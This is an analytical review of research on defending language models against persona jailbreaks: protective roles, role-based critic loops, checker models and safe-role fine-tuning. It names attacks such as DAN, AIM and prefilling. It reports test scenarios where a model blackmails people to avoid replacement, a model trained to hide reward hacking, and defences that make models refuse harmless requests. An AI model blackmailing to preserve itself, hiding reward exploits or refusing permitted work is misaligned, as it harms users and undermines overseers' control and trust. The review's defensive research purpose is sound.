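*Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposed another early defence, the self-reminder. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a safety warning added to the input. Such a warning can tell the model how to behave without changing its identity. Later researchers have directly compared prompts that describe who the model is with prompts that give it rules.

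### A mother and a school principal

Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim for protective roles in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*. Their system prompt tells the model that it is also, in private, a mother and a school principal, and that it will answer as an assistant but never against the values and professional conduct of these roles. Unlike most attack personas, these roles add to the Assistant rather than replace it.

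The researchers compared this prompt with a list of content principles taken from ShieldGemma, a moderation model, and with a prompt containing six worked examples of safe answers. These are the shares of unsafe output on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, when each model answered once with no further checking:

| Model | No defence | Principles | Roles | Six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
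| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 19.8% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4% | 53.2% | 59.0% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.4% | 50.2% | 59.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 34.8% | 35.4% | 31.4% |

The roles reduced every model's unsafe output, from 65% to 38% on average. But the principles did about as well, averaging 37%, and the roles beat them on only two of the five models. The six examples beat the roles on all five. The paper's abstract says that roles consistently outperform these alternatives. On WildJailbreak, this is true only after the researchers add role-based critics to check the answers.

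Roles did better than the principles on two other test sets. On SafeEdit, they produced more safe answers on four of the five models. The largest difference was on DeepSeek-V3, where 74.5% of answers were safe with the roles and 58.5% with the principles. However, Zhou and colleagues had used SafeEdit to choose the roles, trying many candidates on Qwen3-8B and keeping the best pair. SaladBench is better evidence because they did not use it to make that choice. The roles also did better on four of the five models there, by 13 to 27 percentage points, but did worse on DeepSeek-V3 by 13 points.

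A role may therefore work about as well as a short list of rules, and which works better may depend on the model and the test. Pang and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion parameters and found that describing a safe character in the system prompt reduced the average attack success rate only from 37.2% to 33.0%. When they trained the character into the model, the rate was 18.8%.

### How much the choice of role matters

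Zhou and colleagues explain the success of "mother" and "principal" by their connection with protecting children, since content that is safe for children is generally safe. Their own comparison of single roles gives this explanation little support. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B answered safely on SafeEdit with some of them:

| Role in the system prompt | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Mother, father, teacher, principal or scientist | 78.5% |
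| Engineering director | 78.0% |
| Parent | 76.5% |
| Judge | 74.5% |
| Arbitrator or legislator | 73.0% |
| Deontology | 65.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 63.0% |
| Consequentialism | 54.0% |
| None | 54.0% |

All 29 social and professional roles scored between 73.0% and 78.5%. "Engineering director" scored almost as high as "mother", although an engineering director has no special duty to children. The researchers also argue that concrete roles work better than abstract ones, because "mother" beat "parent". The scores imply a test of 200 requests, so those two roles differed by only four answers.

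If almost any occupation gives most of the benefit, the benefit may come from what the prompts have in common. The role description names a role, but it also gives the model a rule not to answer against that role's values and professional conduct. Zhou and colleagues say their prompts isolate the effect of the role, but to do that they would have needed to test either the role or the rule alone.

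The results for the three ethical theories are some evidence that the rule alone is not enough. Consequentialism gave no improvement, so if the researchers used the same wording for it, the name must matter to some extent. Perhaps a model has learned more clearly how a teacher behaves than how to apply a theory.

The researchers also had a model rewrite the role description to suit each request before answering. This raised the share of safe answers on SafeEdit from 79.5% to 83.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 74.5% to 80.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Rewriting the role also involves processing the request, so part of the gain could come from processing it twice.

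### The argument that roles must beat principles

Zhou and colleagues also offer what they call a formal proof that roles are better than principles. They start by assuming that a good answer depends on the right values and on an understanding of how those values apply in the situation. For example, a judge should value fairness but also know to decide by evidence and law.

Let x be the situation, y* the right answer, v* the right values and c* the right understanding. A list of principles supplies a fixed set of values, vₚ. The paper assumes that it supplies no understanding, which can be written as an empty placeholder, c₀. A role supplies both values and understanding. If r* is an ideal role, then:

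P(y* | x, vₚ) < P(y* | x, v*, c₀) < P(y* | x, v*, c*) = P(y* | x, r*)

The first inequality relies on the claim that no list of principles is complete. The second relies on the claim that the right values lead to better answers when the model also understands how to apply them. The final equality holds by definition, because an ideal role is one that gives the model exactly the right values and understanding.

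The conclusion therefore assumes that an ideal role exists and that the defender has found it. The argument does not show that "mother" is an ideal role for any model. A critic could just as well define an ideal list of principles as one that leads the model to the right values and understanding, and then neither method would be better.

It is also doubtful that a model given principles applies them without understanding. To apply a rule against harassment, the model uses what it learned in training to decide what counts as harassment, and it doesn't need a role to do this.

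Jailbreaks cause a further problem, because x includes whatever the user writes. If the user tells the model to play a villain, the context contains two descriptions of who is speaking, and the model may infer values from both. An ideal role would still give the model the right values, but this cannot be assumed. The WildJailbreak results suggest that "mother" and "principal" are some way from ideal, since DeepSeek-V3 still produced unsafe output 59% of the time.

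### Blackmail without a jailbreak

Zhou and colleagues also tested roles on GPT-4.1 in two scenarios developed by Anthropic, in which a model acting as an agent may blackmail a person to protect itself. One scenario involves an extramarital affair and the other a bribe. The "principal" role reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 11% in the affair scenario. In the bribery scenario, "principal" and "mother" together reduced it from 36% to 8%. (The paper's introduction gives an example of a fall from 65% to 8%, which combines the starting rate of one scenario with the final rate of the other.)

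These are large reductions for a one-sentence change, and they apply to what a model does as well as what it writes. But each figure is for the role that worked best in that scenario, and the best role differed between scenarios. A deployer would have to choose a role before knowing which situation the agent would face. The researchers didn't compare the roles with a plain instruction not to threaten anyone, so the test can't show that a role works better than such an instruction.

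The scenarios also have no attacker telling the model to be someone else, so they don't test the protective role against a competing persona. The result is relevant to how a model behaves when acting on its own, but only weakly relevant to persona jailbreaks.

### Describing the model or its task

Wang and colleagues compared a role-oriented prompt with a task-oriented one under six jailbreaks. The role-oriented prompt described the model as a safe, helpful and harmless AI assistant, and the task-oriented prompt told it that its task was to give helpful, accurate and safe responses. Both told the model to refuse harmful requests, but only the role-oriented prompt restated the model's usual identity. The comparison did not test a new persona, such as a mother.

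They then added three examples of ordinary questions and answers to each prompt, such as a question about the capital of France. The table gives the share of safe answers on AdvBench, averaged over the six attacks:

| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role prompt with examples | Task prompt | Task prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 97.8% |
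| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 92.7% | 83.0% |
| Pangu 7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 96.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.4% | 72.5% |

Both prompts worked well without examples. By these figures, the role prompt raised the safe rate by an average of 19.4 percentage points and the task prompt by 15.7. The paper gives averages of 15.2 and 12.8, which don't match its AdvBench table. Most of the role prompt's advantage over the task prompt comes from the version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering. Without that model, the average improvements are 14.6 and 13.2 points.

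The paper's main claim is that examples have opposite effects on the two prompts, improving the role prompt by 2.0 points on average and worsening the task prompt by 6.6. However, the 2.0 is an average over only the three models that improved, while the 6.6 is an average over all five. Over all five models, the role prompt improved by 0.1 points, practically no change. Across all four datasets, examples lowered the safe rate by an average of 0.6 points with the role prompt and 3.0 with the task prompt, and the results varied widely around both averages.

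The evidence suggests that adding examples weakens a role prompt less than a task prompt, but it does not show that examples strengthen a role prompt. There are exceptions, such as Qwen3-8B, where examples improved the task prompt by 4.7 points. The worst result was on Qwen 7B, where adding three harmless questions and answers lowered the task prompt's score by 21.2 points to 75.3%, below the 79.0% that the model scored with no defence.

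Wang and colleagues also tried examples in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. These lowered the average safe rate by 0.9 points for the role prompt and 8.7 points for the task prompt. With the reasoning model, the role prompt's safe rate fell from 90.8% to 77.6%. The researchers advise caution with reasoning models, and note that they tested mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no closed models.

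### Protection against role-play attacks

Three of the six attacks assign the model a role: "Do Anything Now", an evil character, and AIM, which assigns an amoral AI persona. Wang and colleagues don't report how well the role prompt worked against these three, which would be the most important result for persona jailbreaks. They give separate results for each attack on only one model, Pangu 7B, and only without a defence.

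| Attack on undefended Pangu 7B | Assigns a persona | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forced agreeable opening | No | 63.1% |
| AIM | Yes | 72.1% |
| Ban on refusal phrases | No | 85.6% |
| Do Anything Now | Yes | 89.2% |
| Evil character | Yes | 97.3% |
| Request written as a poem | No | 98.5% |

On Pangu, the role prompt raised the average safe rate to 94.9%, leaving 5.1% of answers unsafe. The unsafe rates for the six attacks must therefore add up to 6 × 5.1 = 30.6 percentage points. AIM alone had an unsafe rate of 27.9% before the defence, so the published figures are compatible with a role prompt that had no effect on AIM but prevented nearly all unsafe answers to the other five attacks.

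The result for Qwen3-8B is clearer. Its safe rate averaged 98.8% across the six attacks, so its unsafe rates add up to only 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 points, and its safe rate was at least 92.8% under each attack. On this model, a short description of a safe assistant was an effective defence against personas that attackers assigned.

These were fixed, well-known prompts from 2023 or earlier. An attacker who can see or guess the defence could write a persona to get around it, and the comparison does not include such an attack. The effect of Park, Kim and colleagues' conscientious personality depended heavily on the attack, so this defence might also work less well against attacks that were not tested.

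A protective role may also weaken during a long conversation. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their roles last. In *Persistent Personas?*, refusal rates drifted back towards ordinary levels, which made harmful compliance less frequent, but the same drift could remove the benefit of a protective role.

### An explanation built into the theorems

Wang and colleagues propose two mechanisms to explain their results. In their account, examples of safe behaviour strengthen the model's identity as a safe assistant when used with a role prompt, and draw attention away from the instruction when used with a task prompt. They state both mechanisms as theorems and describe their experiments as validating them.

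The first uses Bayes' rule, in a similar way to the character inference explanation of jailbreaks. Let s be the system prompt and F the set of examples, each with a question xᵢ and an answer yᵢ. The odds that the model is continuing the text of a safe assistant are then:

log [P(safe | s, F) / P(unsafe | s, F)] = log [P(safe | s) / P(unsafe | s)] + Σᵢ log [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, safe) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, unsafe)]

The sum on the right is the effect of the examples. It does not contain s, because the paper assumes that the answers depend only on the question and the kind of assistant. The examples should therefore help a task prompt exactly as much as a role prompt. An unsafe assistant would also name the capital of France correctly, so examples with questions like that should hardly help either prompt.

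The second theorem concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. The weights add up to 1, so adding examples tends to leave less for the instruction. But the same loss applies to any text in the system prompt, including a description of a role. According to the proof, examples also push the task instruction into the middle of the context, where models retrieve information less reliably. But the paper's definition of a defended prompt puts the system prompt first and the examples after it, whether the system prompt describes a role or a task.

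The theorems predict opposite effects only because the researchers apply one mechanism to role prompts and the other to task prompts, which assumes the difference they set out to explain. They did not measure attention, and they call the explanations hypotheses in their list of limitations. The mechanisms could still be real. Researchers could test them by keeping the examples fixed and measuring how much attention the model gives to each kind of prompt.

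### The missing test on harmless requests

A protective role could raise the safe rate by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Neither of the main studies of role prompts rules this out. Zhou and colleagues report results on five safety benchmarks, but they don't report how often the roles make a model refuse harmless requests.

One of the paper's examples suggests this could be a problem. A user asks how someone might try to discredit legitimate voices of dissent. The model with principles describes misinformation and censorship in general terms, which the paper counts as a failure. The model with roles refuses, citing its values as a mother and a school principal, which the paper counts as a success. But a journalist or a student of politics could have good reasons to ask the question, and a general answer would do little to help a government silence its critics.

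The response times are also consistent with more refusals. Qwen3-8B took 1.9 seconds on average to answer on SafeEdit with the two roles, and 3.7 seconds without a defence. Zhou and colleagues attribute a similar speed-up with a single role to safe answers being shorter than harmful ones. Short refusals are welcome on harmful requests, but the researchers did not check whether harmless requests received them too.

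Wang and colleagues combined their six jailbreaks with requests from XSTest, a benchmark for detecting over-refusal. Refusal rates ranged from 34.5% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B to 83.4% for Llama 2 7B. They interpret the high rates as over-refusal. However, XSTest also contains harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and the jailbreak text gives a model another reason to refuse the harmless ones. The paper doesn't break these results down by defence, so they don't show whether a role prompt makes over-refusal worse.

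A safe role might also make the model refuse more harmless requests, because Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mainly shift a model's caution. The size of this effect can be estimated using d′, their measure of how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The two roles raised DeepSeek-V3's safe rate on WildJailbreak from 18.6% to 41.0%. If all the safe answers were refusals, the model originally refused 5% of harmless requests, and the roles made it more cautious without changing d′, it would now refuse about 16% of harmless requests. The true figure could be much lower, but measuring it would require running the same prompt on harmless requests.

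## Giving a role to the model that checks

A protective role in the answering model's system prompt has to compete with whatever persona the attacker assigns. A defender can avoid this by using a second model call to judge the answer. This checker may be the same model, even with the same role, but it has its own system prompt and takes no part in the conversation it judges.

An instruction to speak as a smuggler tells the answering model how to continue, but the checker reads it as part of the material to assess, much as a moderator reads a reported message. The checker also has a simpler task. It only chooses between labels such as "accept" and "reject", so rejecting a request can't be out of character.

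Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play weakens the difference inside the model between harmful and harmless requests mainly at the point where the answer begins. A model that only has to classify the text may make better use of this difference than one that has to start a reply.

The attacker can still influence the checker, which reads text that the attacker wrote or shaped. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave models a separately trained "honest persona" to review their answers. This persona held up against attacks aimed at the main model but could fail when attacked directly. A defender can reduce the risk by showing the checker only the answer. Shah and colleagues did this when they used GPT-4 to grade their experiments, giving it each answer and a category of harm but not the persona or the request. However, the checker then lacks context, and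 a list of drug doses could be medical advice or part of a plan to poison someone, depending on the question.

### The critic loop

Zhou and colleagues combined both approaches, giving the roles of mother and school principal to the answering model and to role-based critics that check its work. The answering model first drafts a reply, y₀, to the request x. Each critic r reads the draft and returns a verdict, Cᵣ(y₀ | x), which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. If every critic accepts, the user receives the draft. Any critic that rejects it also writes feedback, f, and the answering model uses this to revise the draft:

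yₜ₊₁ = E(yₜ, fₜ, x)

Here E stands for the revision step and t counts the rounds. The critics then judge the new version. The loop stops when they all accept it or after a fixed number of rounds, which was two in the main experiments.

One rejection is enough to force a revision, so each extra critic makes the loop stricter. Suppose each critic catches 70% of unsafe drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Two critics would catch 1 − 0.3² = 91% of unsafe drafts and wrongly reject 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of harmless ones. Five would catch 99.8% and wrongly reject 22.6%.

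On the SafeEdit benchmark, Qwen3-8B's average share of safe answers rose from 83.7% with one role to 85.8% with two and 86.6% with five. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the roles cover each other's blind spots. But giving more critics a veto would tend to raise the share of safe answers even if every critic had the same blind spots, as long as their other errors differed.

Most of the improvement from revising came in the first round, with small gains up to the third. With two roles and two rounds, Qwen3-8B took an average of 4.4 seconds per answer, more than twice as long as with the same roles and no critics.

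### How much the critics add

The paper's abstract reports that DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe output on WildJailbreak fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. Putting the roles in the answering model's prompt reduced the rate to 59.0%, and adding the critics reduced it to 3.6%, so the critics account for 55.4 of the 77.8 percentage points. The critics' share was about the same on Gemma 3 12B. On the other three models, more than half of the reduction came from the roles in the answering model's prompt.

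The fairest comparison is with a list of principles in the same loop, where the principles guide both the answering model and the critic for the same number of rounds. These are the rates of unsafe output on WildJailbreak before and after adding critics:

| Model | Roles, without → with critics | Principles, without → with critics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.0% → 3.6% | 53.2% → 32.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.0% → 11.0% | 50.2% → 30.0% |
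| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% → 12.6% | 34.8% → 30.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0% → 3.0% | 19.8% → 13.6% |

Roles and principles were about equally effective without critics, but roles were clearly better when critics were added, so the advantage of roles on this benchmark comes mainly from the checking.

The table also gives a rough lower limit on the share of unsafe drafts the critics caught, because an unsafe draft can only become safe if a critic rejects it. For DeepSeek-V3 with roles, the limit is (59.0 − 3.6) ÷ 59.0 = 94%. The role-based critics caught at least 64% on each of the four models, while the limits for the principle-based critics range from 13% to 40%. DeepSeek-V3 therefore wrote many unsafe answers as a mother and principal, then rejected nearly all of them as a critic with one of the same roles. This fits the idea that a model can recognise harm it fails to refuse, but it would also happen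 if the critics rejected almost every draft, safe or unsafe.

The comparison may also favour roles because it used two role-based critics, either of which could reject a draft. Only one critic seems to have applied the principles, since the first round of checking added about 1.2 seconds with principles, compared with 1.0 seconds with one role-based critic and 2.4 seconds with two.

The size of the advantage also depends on the benchmark. When both methods used critics, roles outperformed principles by 6 to 25 percentage points on SaladBench, but on SafeEdit the difference was only 1.5 points for three of the five models, or three answers if the test had 200 requests.

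Zhou and colleagues also tried the critics without giving the answering model a role. On SafeEdit, this raised Qwen3-8B's safe rate by 16 points, to about 70%. Giving roles only to the answering model raised it to 79.5%, and using both raised it to 87.0%. In this test, roles therefore helped more in the answering model than in the critic, unlike in DeepSeek-V3's results on WildJailbreak.

Two missing comparisons make it hard to judge what the critics' roles contribute. The researchers did not test a critic with neither a role nor a list of principles, so some of the benefit may come from having any second check. They also did not run the loop on harmless requests, so the results can't rule out that the critics reject nearly every draft.

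The same problem affects a smaller test in the paper that is directly relevant to persona jailbreaks. The researchers asked four models to classify 50 malicious role descriptions, half overtly harmful and half more subtle. The models identified 98% to 100% as malicious, but a checker that called everything malicious would have scored 100%, because the set contained no harmless roles. The test therefore doesn't show whether these models would accept a villain in a game or a murderer in a novel.

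### Stricter or more accurate

A role can make a checker catch more harmful answers by helping it tell them from harmless ones. It can also do so by making the checker stricter, but then the checker flags more harmless answers too. The measure Gupta and Tanwisuth use, d′, rises only in the first case.

Shah and colleagues' grader can illustrate the difference. Its prompt told GPT-4 that it was a "sensitive content moderator", but GPT-4 still missed about a third of the harmful answers in a sample of 300. The researchers did not test the grader without this role, so the role's effect is unknown. The first row below gives approximate results calculated from the published precision and recall, and the other rows are hypothetical.

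| Grader | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 79 | 41 | 8 | 172 | 83.7% |
| Stricter only | 108 | 12 | 37 | 143 | 83.7% |
| Better at telling them apart | 108 | 12 | 8 | 172 | 93.3% |

The stricter grader has the same d′ as the original, about 2.1. It flags 29 more harmful answers but also 29 more harmless ones, so its accuracy is the same. A study that reported only accuracy would find no effect, while one that reported only the share of harmful answers caught would find a large improvement.

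The downside of a stricter grader also depends on how common harmful answers are. They made up 40% of this sample, but would normally be a far smaller share of the answers a company checks. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the original grader would catch 66 of them and flag about 440 harmless answers. The stricter one would catch 90 and flag about 2,000 harmless answers.

Dietz and colleagues' honest persona is an example of better discrimination. They tested it on a model that another team had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward system and to hide this. The best version caught 96.6% of the affected answers, compared with 46.1% for an ordinary Llama model reviewing the same answers. It passed only slightly fewer clean answers, 95.3% compared with 98.3%. Its d′ was about 3.5, compared with 2.0 for the Llama model. However, the honest persona had special training and access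 to the internal states of the model it reviewed, so the result doesn't show that a role in a prompt could do the same.

### Political and personal traits in moderation

Content moderation allows a more controlled test, because researchers can use posts that people have already labelled. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave six open models personas from a collection of 200,000 synthetic descriptions. Each model answered a 62-question political test under each persona. The researchers then chose 100 personas from each corner of a political map with axes from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Three text models used these personas to classify 10,000 posts as hate speech or not, and three models that can process images classified 458 memes.

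The personas hardly changed the text models' accuracy, which rose by an average of 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. The researchers also describe the changes in the image models as negligible, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model is the one clear exception. Its accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3%, and it caught fewer than one hateful meme in ten under every group of personas.

Strictness changed more consistently. Personas from the libertarian left usually flagged the most content, and those from the authoritarian right tended to be more reluctant. The table gives approximate results for Qwen2.5 32B per 10,000 posts, worked out from the published rates:

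| Personas | Hateful, caught | Hateful, missed | Not hateful, flagged | Not hateful, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 1,615 | 562 | 1,295 | 6,528 |
| Libertarian left | 1,732 | 444 | 1,518 | 6,306 |

The libertarian-left personas caught 117 more hateful posts but wrongly flagged 223 more non-hateful ones. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 80.3%, while d′ was nearly the same for both groups, at 1.6 and 1.7. The personas therefore mainly shifted the threshold for flagging a post. The same was true of Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama 3.1 70B, d′ rose from about 1.5 to 1.7, so that model may have become slightly better at telling hateful posts from others, although its accuracy fell by a percentage point.

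A persona's average strictness can hide differences in how it treats attacks on different groups. Civelli and colleagues also tested 688 hateful posts about political groups such as communists and conservatives. The personas tended to defend their own side and understate the harm of attacks on the other. A persona could make a checker too strict about one kind of content and too lenient about another. All the posts were hateful, so this test couldn't measure false alarms.

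Personas also made all six models less accurate, by between 0.4 and 3.5 percentage points, at the harder task of identifying which group a post or meme targeted. But the researchers chose these personas for their extreme politics, so the results don't show how well a role such as "careful moderator" would work.

A defender can't safely choose a role for the checking model by asking what kind of person would be strict, because personality types can affect models and people differently. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) compared human annotators with four open models assigned Myers–Briggs personality types. People with "feeling" types labelled more content as hateful, while "thinking" and "judging" traits increased the models' confidence that a post was hateful. The models also exaggerated some of the differences between personalities.

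Demographic personas have a similar problem. *Hate Personified* (2024) reports that assigning demographic traits changed how models labelled hate speech, but concludes that a model can't simply replace annotators from the relevant group. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) offers the more optimistic hypothesis that models label hate speech more accurately when their persona belongs to the group under attack. It also warns that flagging too much could unjustly censor speech, so a persona that catches more abuse isn't necessarily a better moderator.

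### Whether expert roles improve accuracy

Evidence from other tasks suggests that roles may not give models useful expertise, so giving a checker the role of a safety specialist may not reduce either kind of mistake. According to Civelli and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on four families of models and found no improvement on factual questions.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles could make models worse. They tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

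| Model | Accuracy without a persona | Accuracy with an expert persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% |

The researchers suggest that a persona shifts a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. A simpler explanation for some of the largest drops may be that the persona interfered with the format of the model's answers. Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Failing to recall some facts should not by itself make a model do worse than guessing.

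MMLU resembles a checker's task in that the model has to choose a label, though it doesn't test whether the model can recognise harm. On MT-Bench, where another model scores written answers out of ten, the longest expert personas improved scores in five of eight categories, including extracting information from text (+0.65), but reduced the coding score by 0.65. This gives some reason to doubt that calling a model a security expert would help it find vulnerabilities in code, although writing code and reviewing it are different tasks.

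Hu and colleagues also tested a "Safety Monitor" persona, which they gave to the answering model rather than to a separate checker. It raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The content of the role seems to have mattered, because on Qwen2.5 7B the average refusal rate across all twelve personas was no higher than with an empty system prompt. But the main results don't include refusals of harmless requests, so the increase could be another change in the model's overall strictness.

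Longer descriptions of the Safety Monitor increased refusals more. On JailbreakBench, the shortest version raised refusals by 8.9 points and the longest by 17.7. Longer expert personas also lowered accuracy more on MMLU, from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest version and to 66.3% with the longest. A defender who writes a more detailed role for a checker could therefore make it both stricter and less accurate, and would need to measure both effects.

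The two R1 models, trained on reasoning examples from a larger model, refused essentially none of the harmful requests, with or without a safety persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of safety examples in that training, and conclude that a persona can only strengthen behaviour that a model still has.

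## Training a safe role into the model

Training can add behaviour that a model lacks, which a persona in a prompt cannot do. It may also make a role harder to displace, because the role no longer depends on written instructions that an attacker's text can contradict. A trained role is also present in every conversation, even when the deployer has written no system prompt.

In terms of character inference, protective prompts and jailbreaks both add evidence about who is speaking, while training changes the starting odds. Enough evidence can still outweigh those odds, so a trained role should make persona attacks harder but not impossible. A trained role may also last longer than a prompted one. Lu and colleagues cite research in which models drifted from prompted personas within a few turns because their attention to the system prompt declined.

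A developer can also train a model to make the same safety decision whatever character it plays, whereas safe-role training tries to make one persona dominant. Li, Wen and colleagues do this in rounds. In each round, an automated search finds personas that weaken the current model's refusals, and the researchers then train the model on those cases to keep its decisions consistent across personas.

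### From questionnaires to a character

Pang and colleagues call their method Supervised Safe-Role Fine-Tuning (SSRFT). They first collected 300 items from a Big Five personality inventory, 60 from a Myers–Briggs test and 249 from the World Values Survey. They rewrote each item to make sense on its own, so "I make friends easily" became a question about whether that statement describes the model. They also added 240 harmful questions, in Chinese and English, that the character would refuse.

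Next, they had Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, write a profile of a fictional Chinese person who is honest, kind, polite and principled. The person also had to be competent at nearly everything a language model does, including mathematics and art.

Qwen3-Max then answered all the questions in character and graded its own answers from 0 to 10. It rewrote any answer that scored below 6, up to five times, and the researchers reviewed the remaining failures by hand. In character, the model bases its refusals on principles. When asked how to force employees to sign illegal contracts, it cites professional ethics and human dignity, while without the profile it mostly cites labour law.

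A model trained only on questionnaires might learn the format instead of the character, so the fourth step was to rewrite the items as everyday situations. For example, the item about making friends became a scene in which the model has moved to a new neighbourhood and a neighbour invites it to a small gathering.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the questions and answers, leaving out the profile. The model learns to give, without a description of the character, the answers that Qwen3-Max gave with one:

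P(answer | question; trained weights) ≈ P(answer | question, safe role)

Training a model with 4 billion parameters took about four and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

### Why personality questions reveal a role

Pang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain their choice of questions. If the question Q does not depend on the role R, the probability of the role given an answer A is:

P(R | Q, A) = P(A | Q, R) × P(R) / Σᵣ [P(A | Q, r) × P(r)]

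The sum covers every role r that could have produced the answer. An answer identifies a role well if that role would probably give it and the others probably would not.

Suppose two roles, one honest and one dishonest, are equally likely at first. Both would name Paris as the capital of France 99% of the time, so that answer leaves the probability of the honest role at 50%. If the honest role would offer to return a lost wallet 90% of the time and the dishonest one 30%, a single offer raises the probability to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. Five independent answers, each three times as likely to come from the honest role, would raise it from 50% to 99.6%.

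The formula measures how well an answer identifies a role, not how much the answer matters for safety. An answer about making friends distinguishes a reserved character from an outgoing one, but either could refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The method therefore depends on models already associating honesty and kindness with refusing to help with harm, or learning to do so from the 240 refusals.

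### Results against ordinary refusal training

The researchers compared SSRFT with ordinary refusal training. The ordinary training used the same 240 harmful questions with standard refusals, and general conversations in place of the persona data. The two datasets had almost the same number of tokens. Four models were base models and two were instruct models, which had already been through post-training. One base model, LRC-4B, was trained on the outputs of an instruct model and probably inherited some of its refusals.

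Some tests used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer. Refusal training often changes little beyond those first words, so an opening that agrees to the request can undo much of its effect. Each cell in the table's second and third columns gives the attack success rate before training, after refusal training and after safe-role training. The last column covers only the two trained versions. The averages in the second and third columns cover different sets of requests, so they are not comparable.

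| Model | Attack success | Attack success with a supplied opening | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.6 / 14.1 / 14.4% | 59.6 / 41.3 / 19.6% | 24.0 / 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.6 / 7.7 / 1.8% | 75.9 / 65.1 / 23.3% | 24.4 / 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 / 15.3 / 8.7% | 70.4 / 42.6 / 16.5% | 30.0 / 54.0% |
| LRC-4B | 37.2 / 22.2 / 18.8% | 24.7 / 12.7 / 5.0% | 49.6 / 48.8% |
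| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 24.1 / 20.6 / 21.9% | 22.5 / 17.2 / 28.6% | 26.4 / 42.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.5 / 0.9 / 3.5% | 2.0 / 6.7 / 1.9% | 56.8 / 66.4% |

The safe role's clearest advantage was against prefilling. On all four base models, the attack succeeded less than half as often after safe-role training as after refusal training.

The most relevant test for persona jailbreaks put harmful questions into templates from Shen and colleagues' study of "Do Anything Now". On Llama, these attacks succeeded 66.6% of the time before training, 30.1% after refusal training and 13.7% after safe-role training. But on Qwen2.5 3B the two kinds of training gave about equal results, and LRC-4B still gave harmful answers 48.4% of the time with the safe role.

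Pang and colleagues also tested Gemma on AdvBench, which shared no requests with the training data. The attack success rate fell from 94.4% to 16.7% with refusal training and to 2.3% with the safe role. They take this as evidence that the role generalises, although the requests did not include a jailbreak.

Results were weaker on the instruct models. Refusal training gave both of them a lower average attack success rate than the safe role did. With a supplied opening, the safe role made Qwen2.5 3B Instruct more vulnerable than it had been before any extra training, and the attack success rate on AdvBench requests rose from 34.2% to 49.0%. Pang and colleagues suggest that an instruct model already has a settled character, which the new training disturbs. These results make the method less useful for protecting a finished product, though a company could apply it to its own base model during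 post-training.

Safe-role training hardly changed the model's general ability. Across nine tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge, the average score fell by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

The safe role caused less over-refusal than refusal training on five of the six models. It also usually left a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as measured by Gupta and Tanwisuth's d′. If every failed attack and every harmless request without a full answer counts as a refusal, d′ rises from about 0.5 with refusal training to 1.5 with the safe role on Llama, and from 0.7 to 1.9 on Gemma. It falls only on Qwen3 4B Instruct, from 2.5 to 2.2.

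However, the over-refusal comparison leaves out the untreated models, on the grounds that they already answered most harmless requests. After safe-role training, Llama fully answered only 54% of the harmless requests, so both kinds of training probably made it refuse them much more often.

### How much the character contributes

It is less clear that these improvements come from the model adopting a character. Refusals made up 48% of the ordinary refusal dataset but only about 16% of the safe-role dataset, assuming one everyday scenario per questionnaire item, as the published batch sizes imply. A smaller share of refusals might reduce over-refusal regardless of the character expressed in the other answers. Pang and colleagues did not train a model on the persona data without the refusals, or repeat the method with an ordinary character.

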